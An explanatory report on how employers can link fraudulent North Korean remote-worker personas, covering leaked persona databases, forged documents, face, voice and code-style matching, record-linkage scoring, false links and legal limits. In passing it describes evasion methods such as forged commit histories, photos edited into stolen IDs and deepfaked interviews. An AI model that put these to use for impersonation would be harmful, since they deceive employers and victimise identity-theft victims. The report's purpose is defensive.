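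In September 2024 someone on the team uploaded a copy of its database to GitLab by mistake. The team had encrypted parts of it but left the key in code on the same site, so GitLab could read those too. The database listed 135 personas from eleven countries, most often Serbia. GitLab treats 135 as a minimum, because the team's programming work increased sharply over the next three months. The team also copied at least 48 private codebases it had gained access to.

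The database recorded whether each account had passed an identity check, and just over 40 percent of the attempts had succeeded. If 95 percent of honest users pass the same checks (an invented figure), a pass would be only about 2.4 times as likely from an honest user as from one of these personas (0.95 divided by 0.4). A "verified" label on a networking profile is therefore modest evidence that the person exists.

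The server and its database linked the 135 personas, but an employer would have seen only one developer with a passport and a profile. Programmers save their work in *commits*, changes to a codebase that carry the author's name and email address. Committing under the wrong name is a common mistake that would link two personas directly, so the team's software attached the right name to each commit.

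The other collection belonged to a single worker who ran at least 21 personas between May 2021 and February 2025, probably from Russia towards the end. The worker kept a folder for each identity, with papers, résumés, signatures and payment card details. The names came from real people in five countries. For five of the eight American identities, the worker edited their own photograph into the stolen documents and left the other details valid, presumably because they expected to appear on camera.

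GitLab could link all 21 personas because their folders were in one project. Someone who had only the identity documents could have linked the five that showed the worker's face, or 10 of the 210 possible pairs. The worker also had editable templates for the documents of nine countries. GitLab found some of these templates on sale online, so two forgeries made from the same template may come from different customers of the same seller.

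GitLab also describes a worker in Moscow who used several AI services to turn ordinary photographs of themselves into professional portraits. The worker uploaded the originals too, and their location data pointed to a district in central Moscow. The originals also linked portraits that an employer would otherwise have had to match by face.

### Following one email address through public code

GitLab could read private projects on its own servers, but outsiders can also find links between identities. The security company Group-IB started with one email address from GitLab's published list and found an account using it on the code-sharing site GitHub. In October 2023 the account's owner advertised for work as Nicolas Sammaritano, a web developer in Buenos Aires. In May 2024 the same account carried an advertisement from Caddo Smith of Texas, with much the same technical experience.

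GitHub keeps old versions of files, so editing a persona's files does not remove the earlier versions. Group-IB found an edited portrait of Smith and, earlier in the file history, a photograph that looked like the unedited source. Commits exposed the email address of another contributor, whose files also referred to Smith. An account that followed the first one displayed nearly identical projects, and its portfolio and résumé used two more names.

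One repository contained an archive with folders for two personas. One folder held a generated California driving licence whose photograph also appeared elsewhere in the repositories. The other held much more, including account details for job sites, payment services and remote desktop programs. A collection of prepared answers to employers, with files dating back to 2021, used at least five more first names. Some of the network's accounts were still active in March 2026, after GitLab had published its findings.

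An account that changes its owner's name and country within seven months but keeps the same career almost certainly belongs to one operator. Similar projects are weaker evidence of a shared operator, because anyone can copy public code and many beginners build portfolios from the same lessons. One account following another is even weaker evidence.

Accounts can also change hands. Group-IB traced a contact in the network to a 2021 forum post seeking verified accounts on Upwork, a freelance job site, and according to a note in the archive, one persona's account came from a broker. Group-IB also suspects that operators passed persona packages between working groups. A long-lived account may therefore link a seller and a buyer, or two teams that used it at different times.

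An employer can run similar checks on its own applicants. In *Extending GitLab's Findings*, Shahbuddin and Halbert (2026) describe how their company, Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices and video, started from one confirmed case and found 23 more suspicious applicants dating back to 2023. These applications shared identical résumés under different names, the same obscure employers, reused code, and overlapping phone numbers or email patterns.

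The figures come from Pindrop's own hiring records, and the company does not report how many innocent people the same search would have flagged. None of the confirmed fraudsters appeared to use a system newer than Windows 10 or a 2019 version of macOS. Pindrop considers this consistent with a shared pool of machines, but the pattern may come from the measurement, because common browsers report these same versions on newer computers.

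### When the name is the only link

Investigators usually err by missing that two names belong to one operator, but they can also link personas that belong to different operators. Okta's *The North Korean on your payroll* follows a persona it calls EM, whose operator had copied a real person's identity document from a photograph on Facebook and changed the picture and signature. Okta then found other professional profiles in the same name, with a different face, city and career. They could be an older version of the persona or the work of another operator who had found the same document. Because anyone who finds a stolen name can use it, a shared name is weaker evidence of a common operator than identity documents kept in the same folder.

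EM's GitHub account displayed thousands of contributions going back to 2011, but someone had forged the commit dates. GitHub's records showed that the oldest project dated from December 2024. Another operator, whom Okta calls JJ, gave recruiters a stranger's real LinkedIn profile and changed the persona's name to match. If a recruiter had asked, the listed employer would have confirmed that such a person had worked there. Each discovery discredits one persona but provides no evidence about others.

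Generating a new résumé and portfolio for each identity avoids the links that copying creates, and Group-IB found evidence that ChatGPT was already being used to help write job applications. An account with a long history is harder to produce. GitLab advises employers to be highly suspicious of applicants whose profile and portfolio links are dead, because platforms remove operators' accounts. Operators respond by building up personas over time. They can avoid that work by buying an old account, but the seller may remember them.

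### Two sets of papers from one photographer

Huntress found unusually direct evidence at the Australian customer that suspected three of its workers. Two of them had stored photographs of a Chinese identity card, a passport and an electricity bill in their company file storage, apparently to prove their identities when they joined. Each document looked plausible alone, but the documents had a great deal in common, some of which honest colleagues could also share.

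| What the two sets shared | Possible innocent explanation | What the match connects |
|---|---|---|
| The same damage on the back of the identity card | Almost none, since each person has their own card | One original card |
| Passport photographs taken eight minutes apart | Two colleagues photographed their papers together | One session, probably one photographer |
| The same model of iPhone | Millions of people own one | Almost nothing alone |
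| Electricity bills with the same layout and similar strange typing errors | Almost none for honest people, but strangers can use the same template | One template |
| Passports issued in Shenzhen one day apart | Relatives or friends applied together | Little alone |
| Identity cards from one police station, valid for identical dates | Neighbours renewed their cards on the same day | Little alone |
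| Homes on the same street | Shared housing | Little alone |

The bills closely resembled a cheap template available online. They contained "dlutter" for "clutter", "hassic" for "hassle", and web links to a power company in Arizona. Huntress concluded that one person had probably created both sets and accidentally used the same card back twice. The phone's clock was set to Moscow time, three hours ahead of UTC, whereas China is eight hours ahead. Workers living in China would have little reason to use that setting, though a phone can keep the wrong time zone.

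A forger who sells to several teams, like the one in Pakistan whom the MSMT described, would leave the same marks on every team's documents. The workers' shared VPN, proxy and hosting services make a common operator more likely than the documents alone would.

In its two cases from August 2026, Huntress found false material that discredited each worker's own persona, but it found no such overlap. A worker at the financial company had downloaded a portrait that was an altered picture of someone else from GitHub. The other suspect's name, birth date and location matched those of a person whose police photograph showed a different face.

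The card and the timestamps linked the two Australian workers because someone had photographed physical objects. Images generated separately for each persona would not share a scratch or a photo session. Many websites also strip camera details from uploaded pictures, so missing details are not suspicious.

### One face or voice under several names

Face-matching software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person usually give similar lists. Voice matching does much the same with recordings of speech. An employer that keeps interview recordings or identity photographs could therefore search them for a person who appears under several names.

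As with typing rhythm, comparing everyone with everyone else produces false matches. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recruitment agency has 10,000 recorded interviews and its software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. The recordings form about 50 million pairs, so the search would return about 50 false matches. If ten operators had each appeared under three names, it could also return up to 30 true matches. Someone would have to review every matched pair, and would find that some were honest applicants who had changed their name and applied again.

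Okta wrote that the 6,500 interviews it studied took place at 500 companies, but CyberScoop reported 5,000 companies for the same research. One of the figures probably has a missing or extra zero. If there were 500 companies, each held 13 of the interviews on average and could have compared them itself, but if there were 5,000, the average was 1.3 and only a supplier that served many companies could have compared them.

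A correct face match identifies only the person on camera. Okta thinks the most successful interviewees in its data, who each had hundreds of interviews, often act as "interview brokers" who win a job and hand it to someone else. If a broker works for several teams, grouping identities by face would wrongly merge those teams.

Face-swapping software replaces the speaker's face in live video. Face matching will therefore miss an operator who uses a new face for each persona, and it will wrongly link separate operators who use the same artificial face. If the software imitates the face on a stolen document, comparing the video with the document will also wrongly confirm the identity. The voice may still identify the speaker, but Microsoft has seen North Korean workers use voice-changing software as well.

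Pindrop reports that one in four of the North Korean applicants it identified used a deepfake in a live interview. It linked one in 343 of its applicants to North Korea, so these deepfakes came from roughly one applicant in 1,400. The company does not say how many people these ratios are based on, and it can count only the deepfakes it noticed. It adds that most confirmed cases were found through signals other than deepfakes. Pindrop also found clear signs of fraud in one applicant in six, about 57 times the North Korean share, so a search for reused material will mostly find other kinds of fraud.

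Interviewers can also expose a persona without any software. In June 2025 Nisos asked its suspicious applicant about a made-up recent hurricane in Florida. He began "How can I say?" and looked at another screen, as he did for other questions. The test suggested that he did not live where he claimed and was probably reading from a script, but it did not link him to another persona.

### Recognising a writer or programmer by style

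*Stylometry* is the measurement of writing style. A program counts features that people seldom think about, such as common words, punctuation and sentence length, and compares the counts. Linking personas requires testing whether two texts have the same author when that author's identity is unknown.

Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, tested whether programs could tell if two texts had the same author. They used more than 150,000 pairs of German texts from a fan fiction website, half with one author and half with two. When the programs compared different kinds of text, such as a review and a forum post, the best F1 score was 0.77. F1 combines the share of same-author pairs that a program finds with the share of its claimed matches that are correct. If both were 77 percent, the likelihood ratio for a match would be about 3.3, far below that of a shared bank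 account. Scores fell by up to 0.21 as the time between the texts grew, in tests covering gaps of up to ten years.

An employer comparing one persona's job application with another's chat messages would face the same difficulty. Operators may also write in a style that is not their own. GitLab reports that the Beijing cell kept samples of how each persona communicated, so that members could take over one another's projects. A match in style might therefore come from members imitating these samples.

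Code has style too. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026), a survey of the field, divides it into the words and symbols a programmer uses, the way they build statements and loops, and the larger organisation of the program. Researchers often measure the last two with an *abstract syntax tree*, a diagram of a program's grammatical structure that stays the same when only the spacing changes.

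*De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) established the method of identifying programmers by their coding style, using C and C++ programs from a coding competition. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) reports that study's accuracy as 94 percent with 1,600 programmers, where random guessing would succeed less than 0.1 percent of the time, and 98 percent with 250. But as Princeton CITP's *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015) explains, the results apply to a closed set, in which the true author is always among the candidates. An employer can't be sure of that, and its programmers follow shared rules and edit one another's code.

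Later work has found where the method fails. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven AI models on about 12,000 pieces of code by 463 developers. Pieces shorter than 200 tokens (words, symbols or parts of them) carried too little style to identify the author, and programmers who solved the same narrow problem tended to write alike. On puzzle solutions, accuracy was 94 percent for C# but 64 percent for C++, although C++ had far more examples. The researchers attribute the gap to more uniform C++ solutions. The C# task was also easier because its examples came from only four people, compared with 142 for C++.

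Like typing rhythm, a code match would identify only the person who did the work, who may be a freelancer serving several operators.

### When AI writes the text or the code

AI assistance replaces much of a programmer's personal style with the tool's. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports up to 95.4 percent accuracy in identifying which of several AI models wrote a C program. *AICD Bench* (2026) argues that naming the exact model becomes impractical as the number of models grows, and that researchers should trace code to a family of related models instead. Code from the same popular model does not by itself show that two personas share an operator, because thousands of honest programmers use that model too.

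*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026, the last with traces of coding agents. Similarity between functions, which could cause false matches in a search by coding style, fell in the Java projects and did not change significantly in the Python ones. The study did not test whether anyone could still tell the programmers apart. There is also little evidence on deliberate rewriting to hide a programmer's style. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (Pordanesh and Tan, 2026) used ten code samples and two models that are now long out of date.

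*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading AI models could name the writer of a single text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers. Its success depended on whether it had been trained on the writer's work. In repeated tests on Reddit comments, it was right every time for 93 percent of comments by users who were very familiar to it, and for 0.4 percent of comments by unfamiliar users. A new persona has no such history, so a model could name its operator only from what that person had published elsewhere.

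The method failed almost completely on AI-written text. Another model, Opus 5.5, correctly named the reviewer for 28 percent of public journal reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written. On the 770 reviews the detector flagged, every model tested was right only 1 to 4 percent of the time. Rewriting human text with an AI model had a smaller effect, cutting accuracy from about 41 percent to about 15 percent on a set of private reviews.

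Rewriting a text can remove its author's style but leave its facts intact. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found that AI models can link pseudonymous accounts to one another, and warns that the risk grows with each small detail a user reveals. A persona's details are often invented, but if an operator gives two personas the same obscure former employer or the same anecdote, that detail links them however it is worded. The link disappears if an AI system invents a separate life for each persona.

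For court work, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recommends treating AI involvement as a competing explanation in any authorship comparison. Two personas may write alike because one person wrote both texts, or because two people used the same AI assistant.

People's prompts to an AI tool may keep some of their writing style even when the tool's output does not. For *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) collected 20 ChatGPT prompts from each of 1,034 users and trained programs on most of them. The best program matched a new prompt to the right user 64 percent of the time, and 43 percent after software had completely reworded the prompt. An employer that provides its workers' AI tools could keep their prompts and compare those from two workers without knowing who wrote them.

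These results also came from a closed set. When the programs had to decide whether a prompt came from any known user, the best one wrongly accepted 38 percent of prompts from unknown users and wrongly rejected 38 percent of prompts from known users. The data set identified users by internet address, so people in one household or office may have counted as a single user. Word choice was the most useful feature, and it partly reflects what someone is working on. Two honest colleagues on the same project could therefore look like one person, while one operator with personas in insurance and gaming could look like two.

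## Combining weak signals without accusing the innocent

Most linking signals are weak evidence on their own, and honest colleagues show many of them. Statisticians combine such evidence with *record linkage*, a method for working out which records belong to the same person. An employer can use the same arithmetic to estimate how likely two workers are to share an operator.

### Scoring a pair of workers

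*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes the first computer program for record linkage, from 1959. It matched 34,138 birth records from British Columbia with 114,471 marriage records. Clerks had misspelt names and written down wrong initials, so no single detail was reliable. The program still found about 98.3 percent of the true matches, and about 0.7 percent of its links were wrong.

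In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned this approach into a general theory. In their notation, a signal's likelihood ratio is *m* ÷ *u*, where *m* is its probability for two records that match and *u* its probability for two that do not. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free record-linkage software, gives the score for a pair as:

score = log₂(λ ÷ (1 − λ)) + log₂(m₁ ÷ u₁) + log₂(m₂ ÷ u₂) + …

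λ is the base rate, the share of all pairs that truly match. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, but the score is easier to read because each point doubles the odds. A score of 0 means a 50 percent chance of a match, and 7 means about 99 percent. Evidence against a match subtracts points. In an example from Splink's guide, date of birth and city together subtract about 3 points, but the email address adds 8, and the pair still has a 99.9 percent probability of matching.

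Unlike a clerk who misspells a name in a birth register by accident, an operator deliberately gives each persona a different name, birth date and career, so differences in those details are almost no evidence that two personas have different operators. Most of the score has to come from things the operator reuses. A rare match counts for more than a common one, just as two records with the first name Xander are likelier to belong to the same person than two with the first name John.

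### Five personas among 10,000 workers

In a hypothetical company with 10,000 remote workers, one operator controls five of them. The workers form about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2), and the five personas form 10 pairs. Before anyone looks at the signals, the chance that a given pair shares the operator is about 1 in 5 million.

The company then compares three signals:

- **Typing delay.** About nine in ten of the personas have a long delay, and so does one in 50 honest workers. Both workers are delayed in about 80 percent of the operator's pairs and 0.04 percent of the others, so the ratio is 2,000.
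- **Working hours.** The hours are similar in 70 percent of the operator's pairs and 10 percent of the others, so the ratio is 7.
- **Pay account.** The operator mostly uses separate accounts, so only 6 percent of the pairs share one. Among the other pairs the rate is 2 in a million, so the ratio is 30,000.

| Evidence | Ratio | Points | Total score | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
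| None yet | – | −22.3 | −22.3 | 0.0000002 | 0.00002% |
| Both delayed | 2,000 | 11.0 | −11.3 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |
| Same hours | 7 | 2.8 | −8.5 | 0.0028 | 0.3% |
| Shared pay account | 30,000 | 14.9 | 6.4 | 84 | 99% |

Delay and working hours together make a pair 14,000 times more likely to share an operator, but the probability is still only 0.3 percent. About 2,000 innocent pairs show both signals, compared with five or six of the operator's. A shared account alone is not enough either, since about 100 innocent pairs share one and the operator is expected to account for less than one pair. The final probability also depends on the estimates, and would be 92 percent instead of 99 with the ratio of 4,000 from the earlier payroll example.

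The 99 percent figure applies only to a pair that shows all three signals. The operator rarely reuses an account, so this search would usually find no such pair and would miss the operator.

A company needs much less evidence to suspect one worker than to link two. Five workers in 10,000 are personas, so any one worker has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being one. If the company reviewed everyone with a long delay, it would check about 200 honest people and find four or five personas. Once it had confirmed one persona, the chance that any other worker shared that persona's operator would be 4 in 10,000, which is 2,000 times the chance for a random pair. A shared pay account alone would then raise the probability to about 92 percent. Investigators therefore have a good reason to start from a confirmed case.

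The base rate of personas in real workforces is uncertain. Gerut (2026), in *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*, reports an estimate from Endorsed, a company that screens job applicants. Endorsed estimates that 47 percent of applications for remote IT jobs in the United States carry patterns linked to North Korean fraud, up from 11 percent in the third quarter of 2024. This figure doesn't measure the share of workers who are personas, because the patterns are only grounds for suspicion and a few operators can send many applications. The security company Recorded Future found one group that used at least 22 personas and sent up to 60 applications a day, according to Salivio (2026), in *North Korean-linked fraud targets 1,100 remote jobs*.

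### When two signals are really one

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is only correct if the signals are independent, meaning that two identities that match on one signal are no more likely to match on another unless the same person is behind both. A married couple who work for the same company break this assumption, because they usually share both a bank account and an address.

In the same invented company, 100 innocent pairs share an account and 200 share an address. If 40 percent of the operator's pairs also share an address, the likelihood ratio for an address is 100,000. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratios for both signals, as if the signals were independent, gives odds of 600 to 1, or a probability of 99.8 percent. But if 90 of the 100 innocent pairs with a joint account are couples who live together, those 90 pairs show both signals. The operator is expected to account for only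 about a quarter of one pair, so the true probability that a pair with both signals belongs to the operator is about 0.3 percent, and almost every such pair is a couple.

The analyst should have asked how much the shared address adds once the shared account is known. Among innocent pairs with a joint account, 90 percent also share an address, compared with 40 percent of the operator's pairs that share an account. The likelihood ratio is about 0.44, so the shared address makes the pair less suspicious. If one facilitator supplied both the account and the house, the operator's figure might also be close to 90 percent, and the address would then add almost nothing.

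Delay and working hours can overlap in the same way. If half of the 200 honest workers with a long delay belonged to one team in Manila, that team alone would add nearly 5,000 innocent pairs that share both the delay and the hours. The odds for the two signals together would fall from 0.0028 to about 0.0009.

Binette and Steorts discuss models that allow for overlap between related signals. In a 2019 study they review, these models improved accuracy when the details being compared were poor at telling people apart, as weak signals are, but made little difference when the details were good. A simpler precaution is to treat related signals as one, for example by counting a shared account and a shared address as a single "household" signal.

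### How one false link joins two groups

After scoring the pairs, software links the pairs that score above a threshold and sorts the workers into clusters. The simplest rule, *transitive closure*, puts two workers in the same cluster whenever a chain of links connects them. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three go in one cluster, even if nobody has compared A with C.

Suppose four engineers share a house in Denver, so their laptops share an address. Five consultants work through a small firm in Toronto, which collects all their pay in one account. Both groups are innocent. Then one engineer and one consultant happen to use the same unusual VPN, and their score passes the threshold. The software merges all nine workers into one cluster that appears to share an address, a bank account and a VPN, which looks very much like the work of a single operator.

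Splink's *Graph metrics* calls a link like this a *bridge*, because removing it would split the cluster in two. Bridges between tightly connected groups are a common sign of a false match. In the example, only one of the 20 possible pairs between Denver and Toronto is linked. Checking the other 19 would turn up no reason to combine the groups.

Records with little information cause the same problem. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri et al., 2026) gives the example of two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle, and a third record that contains only the name. The third record matches both because it has no phone number or address to contradict either. The software then merges the two restaurants without comparing them to each other. A new employee's file may contain just as little information.

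Pavani and colleagues measured the effect of transitive closure on public test data. On a set of five million records, it cut the F1 score from 0.667 to 0.002 because common values linked unrelated records into enormous clusters. On 1,879 bibliographic records, where the original matches were very accurate, it raised the score from 0.321 to 0.885. They consider transitive closure safe when more than 90 percent of the links are correct and dangerous when fewer than half are.

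The remedy is to check every merger. The software compares up to three typical records from each group with those from the other, and merges the groups only if every comparison passes. This kept the score on the five million records at 0.667. On a set of about 194,000 music records, the score was only 0.277, well below the 0.540 without merging, so checking cannot fully make up for poor links.

Other methods look for densely linked groups of records with few links between the groups. Lauren, White and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, tested eleven clustering methods on three simulated data sets and one of South African HIV laboratory records. The best method reduced linkage errors by up to 66 percent compared with transitive closure. They also point out that the risk of merging different people grows with the size of the population, which is a concern for companies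 that want to pool their records.

None of these data sets contained people trying to hide. Only single links may connect a careful operator's personas, so a company that cut every bridge would lose some true clusters too. A person should check what each bridge consists of. For example, when Didenko's customer sent a computer to Chapman's house, the bridge between the two groups was a customer changing supplier.

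### The FBI's advice on identity in depth

In its October 2026 notice, the FBI recommends that companies combine identity checks, access limits and monitoring throughout a worker's employment, not just at hiring. It calls this approach "identity in depth", after "defence in depth", the security practice of using several layers of protection in case one fails.

According to the FBI, no single indicator can reliably identify North Korean remote workers, because their behaviour varies and much of it looks like ordinary remote work. Several behaviours that are innocent on their own can be highly suggestive together. The bureau recommends judging workers on probabilities rather than fixed rules, which are easy to get around. This is close to the reasoning behind record linkage, though the FBI's notice contains no weights or thresholds.

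It also recommends that IT, human resources, security staff and managers combine what they know. In the invented company, the security team might see the delay and payroll would see the shared account, but neither could have reached 99 percent alone. The bureau adds that these workers almost always take data out of the company, a signal that often goes unnoticed. They do so because most have to record their screens to prove that they are working, but the recording happens on the worker's own device, possibly several connections away from the employer's laptop.

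The warning signs justify only closer scrutiny. According to the FBI, aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks" of false positives, which could harm legitimate employees and exclude qualified applicants. It advises companies to adjust their detection carefully, review cases properly and refine the system as they learn how earlier suspicions turned out. Huntress took this approach in its Australian case, checking the three workers' active hours as well as their VPN use.

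The notice mainly covers whether a worker is who they claim to be, so a high combined score for one worker is not evidence about any other worker.

### What each mistake costs

A company that misses an operator risks costly data breaches and possible criminal liability, according to Fisch, Junck and colleagues (2026) in *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud*. Welling and colleagues add that US sanctions law imposes strict liability, so the government can penalise a company that did not know it was paying a North Korean. An innocent person who is falsely accused can lose their job and reputation, and may sue the company for discrimination, defamation or wrongful dismissal.

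Fellegi and Sunter's method has three outcomes: link the pair, do not link it, or set it aside as a "possible link" for a person to review. Binette and Steorts describe a 1968 proposal by Tepping to choose the outcome by expected cost. Suppose, with invented costs, that a review costs 1 unit and always gives the right answer, missing a real link costs 100, and wrongly linking a pair costs 500. Review then has the lowest expected cost for any pair with a link probability between 1 percent and 99.8 percent. Even a pair at 99 percent needs review, because linking it on the score alone has an expected cost of 5 units. A pair at 0.3 percent falls below the range, so the company should leave it alone.

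Some official systems do not have this middle step. Under the UK Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, software compares people's records across prisons, probation and the courts, and treats any pair above a set probability as the same person. A fixed threshold may be reasonable where most pairs have plenty of accurate details, but it would be risky where true pairs are as rare as in the invented company.

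Strict matching rules can also affect some groups more than others. Georgia once required voter registrations to match other official records exactly, so a typing error or a different spelling could put a registration on hold. Binette and Steorts cite research that found the rule could affect mainly non-white voters.

### What the law allows

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment decisions based on national origin or race, and the Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits discrimination by citizenship status and unfair demands for documents when an employer checks a worker's right to work. An employer cannot lawfully single someone out because of an accent, a surname or a perceived nationality. Welling and colleagues advise employers to apply the same checks to everyone in similar roles and to rely on objective signs, such as conflicting identity details or unauthorised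 remote-access software.

Endorsed's data also give a practical reason to avoid such shortcuts. According to Gerut, the most common first names among flagged applications are Sai, Michael, David and Kevin, and 26.5 percent of the applicants claim to live in Texas. Roughly 9 percent of Americans live there, so the likelihood ratio for a Texan address is at most about 3. Sai is a common Indian name, so a filter for it would mostly reject Indian applicants. Endorsed's chief executive, David Head, says that having one of these traits, or even several, should not make someone suspicious.

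The FBI's notice says that requiring a US passport or several forms of identification can make things harder for North Korean workers, but Welling and colleagues warn against demanding more documents than the employment eligibility form requires, insisting on a particular document, or limiting a job to US citizens without a legal basis. Requiring a passport for that form would exclude many people who may lawfully work in the country. Welling and colleagues instead suggest a live video interview with a government-issued photo ID for every remote IT role.

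Laws on biometric data affect face, voice and typing comparisons differently. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and obtain written consent before it collects a face scan or voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A company that searched its old interview recordings for repeated voices could therefore owe money to every Illinois applicant who had not agreed. The Act does not list typing rhythm. The European Union's data protection law defines biometric data more broadly, to include behavioural characteristics, so it can cover typing rhythm used to identify people.

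Rules also apply to general monitoring. New York, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email, internet use or telephone calls. Many signals in a linking score come from logs that a company already keeps for security, but employees may not have been told that the logs would be used to search for operators.

### Names that belong to victims

The FBI considers do-not-hire lists of discovered personas' names unreliable, and such lists can harm identity theft victims.

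The Korea Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms* describes an AI start-up that dismissed a new worker after his internet address matched a known laptop farm in New Mexico. A man in Texas whose identity the worker had stolen then called, confused, because he had received the company's welcome package. If the start-up had put his name on a list and shared it, he could have lost job after job without learning why, while the operator moved on to another name.

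A company can keep the laptop's delivery address, the pay account and the email address instead, since these are more closely tied to the operator. It should still record how it confirmed each one, because an address may have new tenants by the time it matches another applicant, and an account's owner may also have been a victim.

### Before dismissing anyone

A linking score can determine which workers a company checks first, but it should not decide whether to dismiss them. Even when the score links a confirmed persona to a second worker with 92 percent probability, about one such worker in 12 is innocent. The company can check the second worker's identity directly and should base its decision on evidence about that worker.

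Welling and colleagues recommend that lawyers direct the investigation and that the company follow the same steps for workers in similar positions and record the factual basis for each step. During the investigation, the company may need to preserve the logs and restrict the worker's access in proportion to the risk. It can often suspend the worker before making a final decision.

The worker should also have a chance to explain. A couple with a joint account or an employee caring for a parent abroad can clear the matter up in one conversation. The question can be neutral, such as a request to confirm payment details in a live call. A real operator might use the warning to copy or delete data, which is a reason to limit access first.

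State law may require prompt payment of final wages, while sanctions law generally prohibits paying someone connected to North Korea. Welling and colleagues advise companies to consult a lawyer before making any payment after the discovery, and to consider holding the money in a blocked or escrow account. Holding the money would delay an innocent worker's wages, so the company has good reason to determine quickly whether the worker is connected to North Korea.

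### Who can see the links

The joint alert that the FBI published in July 2026 lists warning signs separately for online platforms and for employers. The platform list includes several accounts using the same identity document or internet address. The employer list includes odd video, low rates and requests for cryptocurrency, but no signs that involve comparing workers. This division reflects what platforms and employers can usually see. The group that Recorded Future reported on applied to more than 1,100 companies through at least eight platforms, so most of the companies probably saw very few of its 22 personas.

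The table uses the invented company again, with 10,000 workers and five personas. In the second, third and fourth rows, a staffing agency supplies and pays all the workers. In the last row, the five personas work for five different companies, each with 10,000 remote workers.

| Who compares the records | What they can see | What they miss | Probability for the best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer that hires its staff directly | Pay, documents, equipment and activity | Personas at other companies | 99% |
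| A client company alone | Typing delay and working hours | Pay accounts | 0.3% |
| The staffing agency alone | Pay accounts and documents | Activity on clients' laptops | 0.6% |
| Client and agency together | All three signals | Personas placed by other agencies | 99% |
| Five employers that pool everything | All three signals at all five companies | Personas anywhere else | 77% |

The client and the agency each have only part of the evidence they need. Welling and colleagues point out that companies that outsource IT work are one step removed from hiring, and recommend checking agencies more strictly and putting security commitments in their contracts. A contract could also let the client and the agency compare records about a worker whom either suspects.

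Pooling helps when the five personas work for five different employers, because no single employer has a pair to find. But the pool contains 50,000 workers and about 1.25 billion pairs, 25 times as many as one company has, and still only 10 true pairs. The same three signals therefore give a 77 percent probability that a matching pair is a true one, instead of 99 percent. Real pools would probably do worse, because couples often work for different companies, and people who honestly hold two jobs would match themselves.

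Companies can avoid some of these problems by sharing only what they have confirmed. The start-up in The Korea Daily's account caught its worker one day after he started because someone had already identified the New Mexico farm. Software providers can also search across their customers without customers exchanging files. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (2025), based on the company's own large-scale analysis, shows that these workers also target industries such as finance and healthcare.

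Sharing suspicions is legally riskier than sharing confirmed addresses. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that plans to reject someone because of an outside company's report must normally give them a copy first, and they can dispute errors. A shared database of suspected personas would probably fall under this law. Binette and Steorts call entity resolution (record linkage) "fundamentally antithetic to data privacy" because its purpose is to join information that people gave to separate organisations.

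A neutral third party could reduce the exposure by comparing coded versions of account numbers and telling companies only about matches. The coding would need a secret key, because without one, anyone holding the list could quickly encode every possible nine-digit account number and recover the originals.

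## What changes when AI agents do the work

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step work on a computer with little human input. The effect on detection depends on whether operators use AI this way or only as an assistant that answers questions while a person does the job. If an agent wrote Paul Weaver's code, his laptop might no longer record anyone's typing rhythm or sleeping hours, but someone would still have to receive the laptop, collect the wages and turn up to meetings.

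### How operators use AI today

Microsoft has seen North Korean IT workers use AI to expand their schemes since 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined a large number of accounts that it attributed to these workers. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the most detailed description of what they ask for. The workers seemed unable to write code, fix errors or send a professional message without help. The report's simulated examples include questions about how to use Outlook and what a colleague meant by a message about a picnic.

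About 80 percent of this use was consistent with holding a job. By type of task, 61 percent was front-end development (the parts of a website that users see), 26 percent general programming, 3 percent server-side programming and 10 percent interview preparation. Since programming made up 90 percent in total, roughly a tenth of all use was probably programming for something other than a job, such as a hiring test or a portfolio.

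Anthropic concludes that AI has removed a bottleneck, the years of training that North Korea used to give its IT workers at selected universities. Its findings are fairly good evidence that unskilled workers can hold programming jobs, but not that most operators are unskilled. Anthropic could read the workers' questions but not what their employers thought of the work, and a skilled programmer would ask fewer revealing questions. At least one team could plainly program, since it automated its production of personas on GitLab.

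Eldritch and García later posed as the heads of a cryptocurrency start-up and hired three suspected North Korean developers (*Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2*). They gave each one a virtual desktop, a computer that runs in a data centre and appears in a window on the worker's own screen, and recorded everything done on it. The workers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and copied ChatGPT's answers into other programming tools by hand. One complained to ChatGPT that all the websites offering free test currency now required real money.

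The researchers thought the resulting website looked like generic AI output. They had deliberately cut the workers' network connections and hidden the mouse pointer, so the three may have done worse work than usual. Still, the account describes people directing each step, not an agent working alone.

Fraudulent applicants can also use AI during interviews. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Nisos concluded a suspicious applicant for a job there was getting his answers from an AI tool as he spoke. His résumé copied the job advertisement almost word for word and listed tools that did not exist in the years he claimed to have used them.

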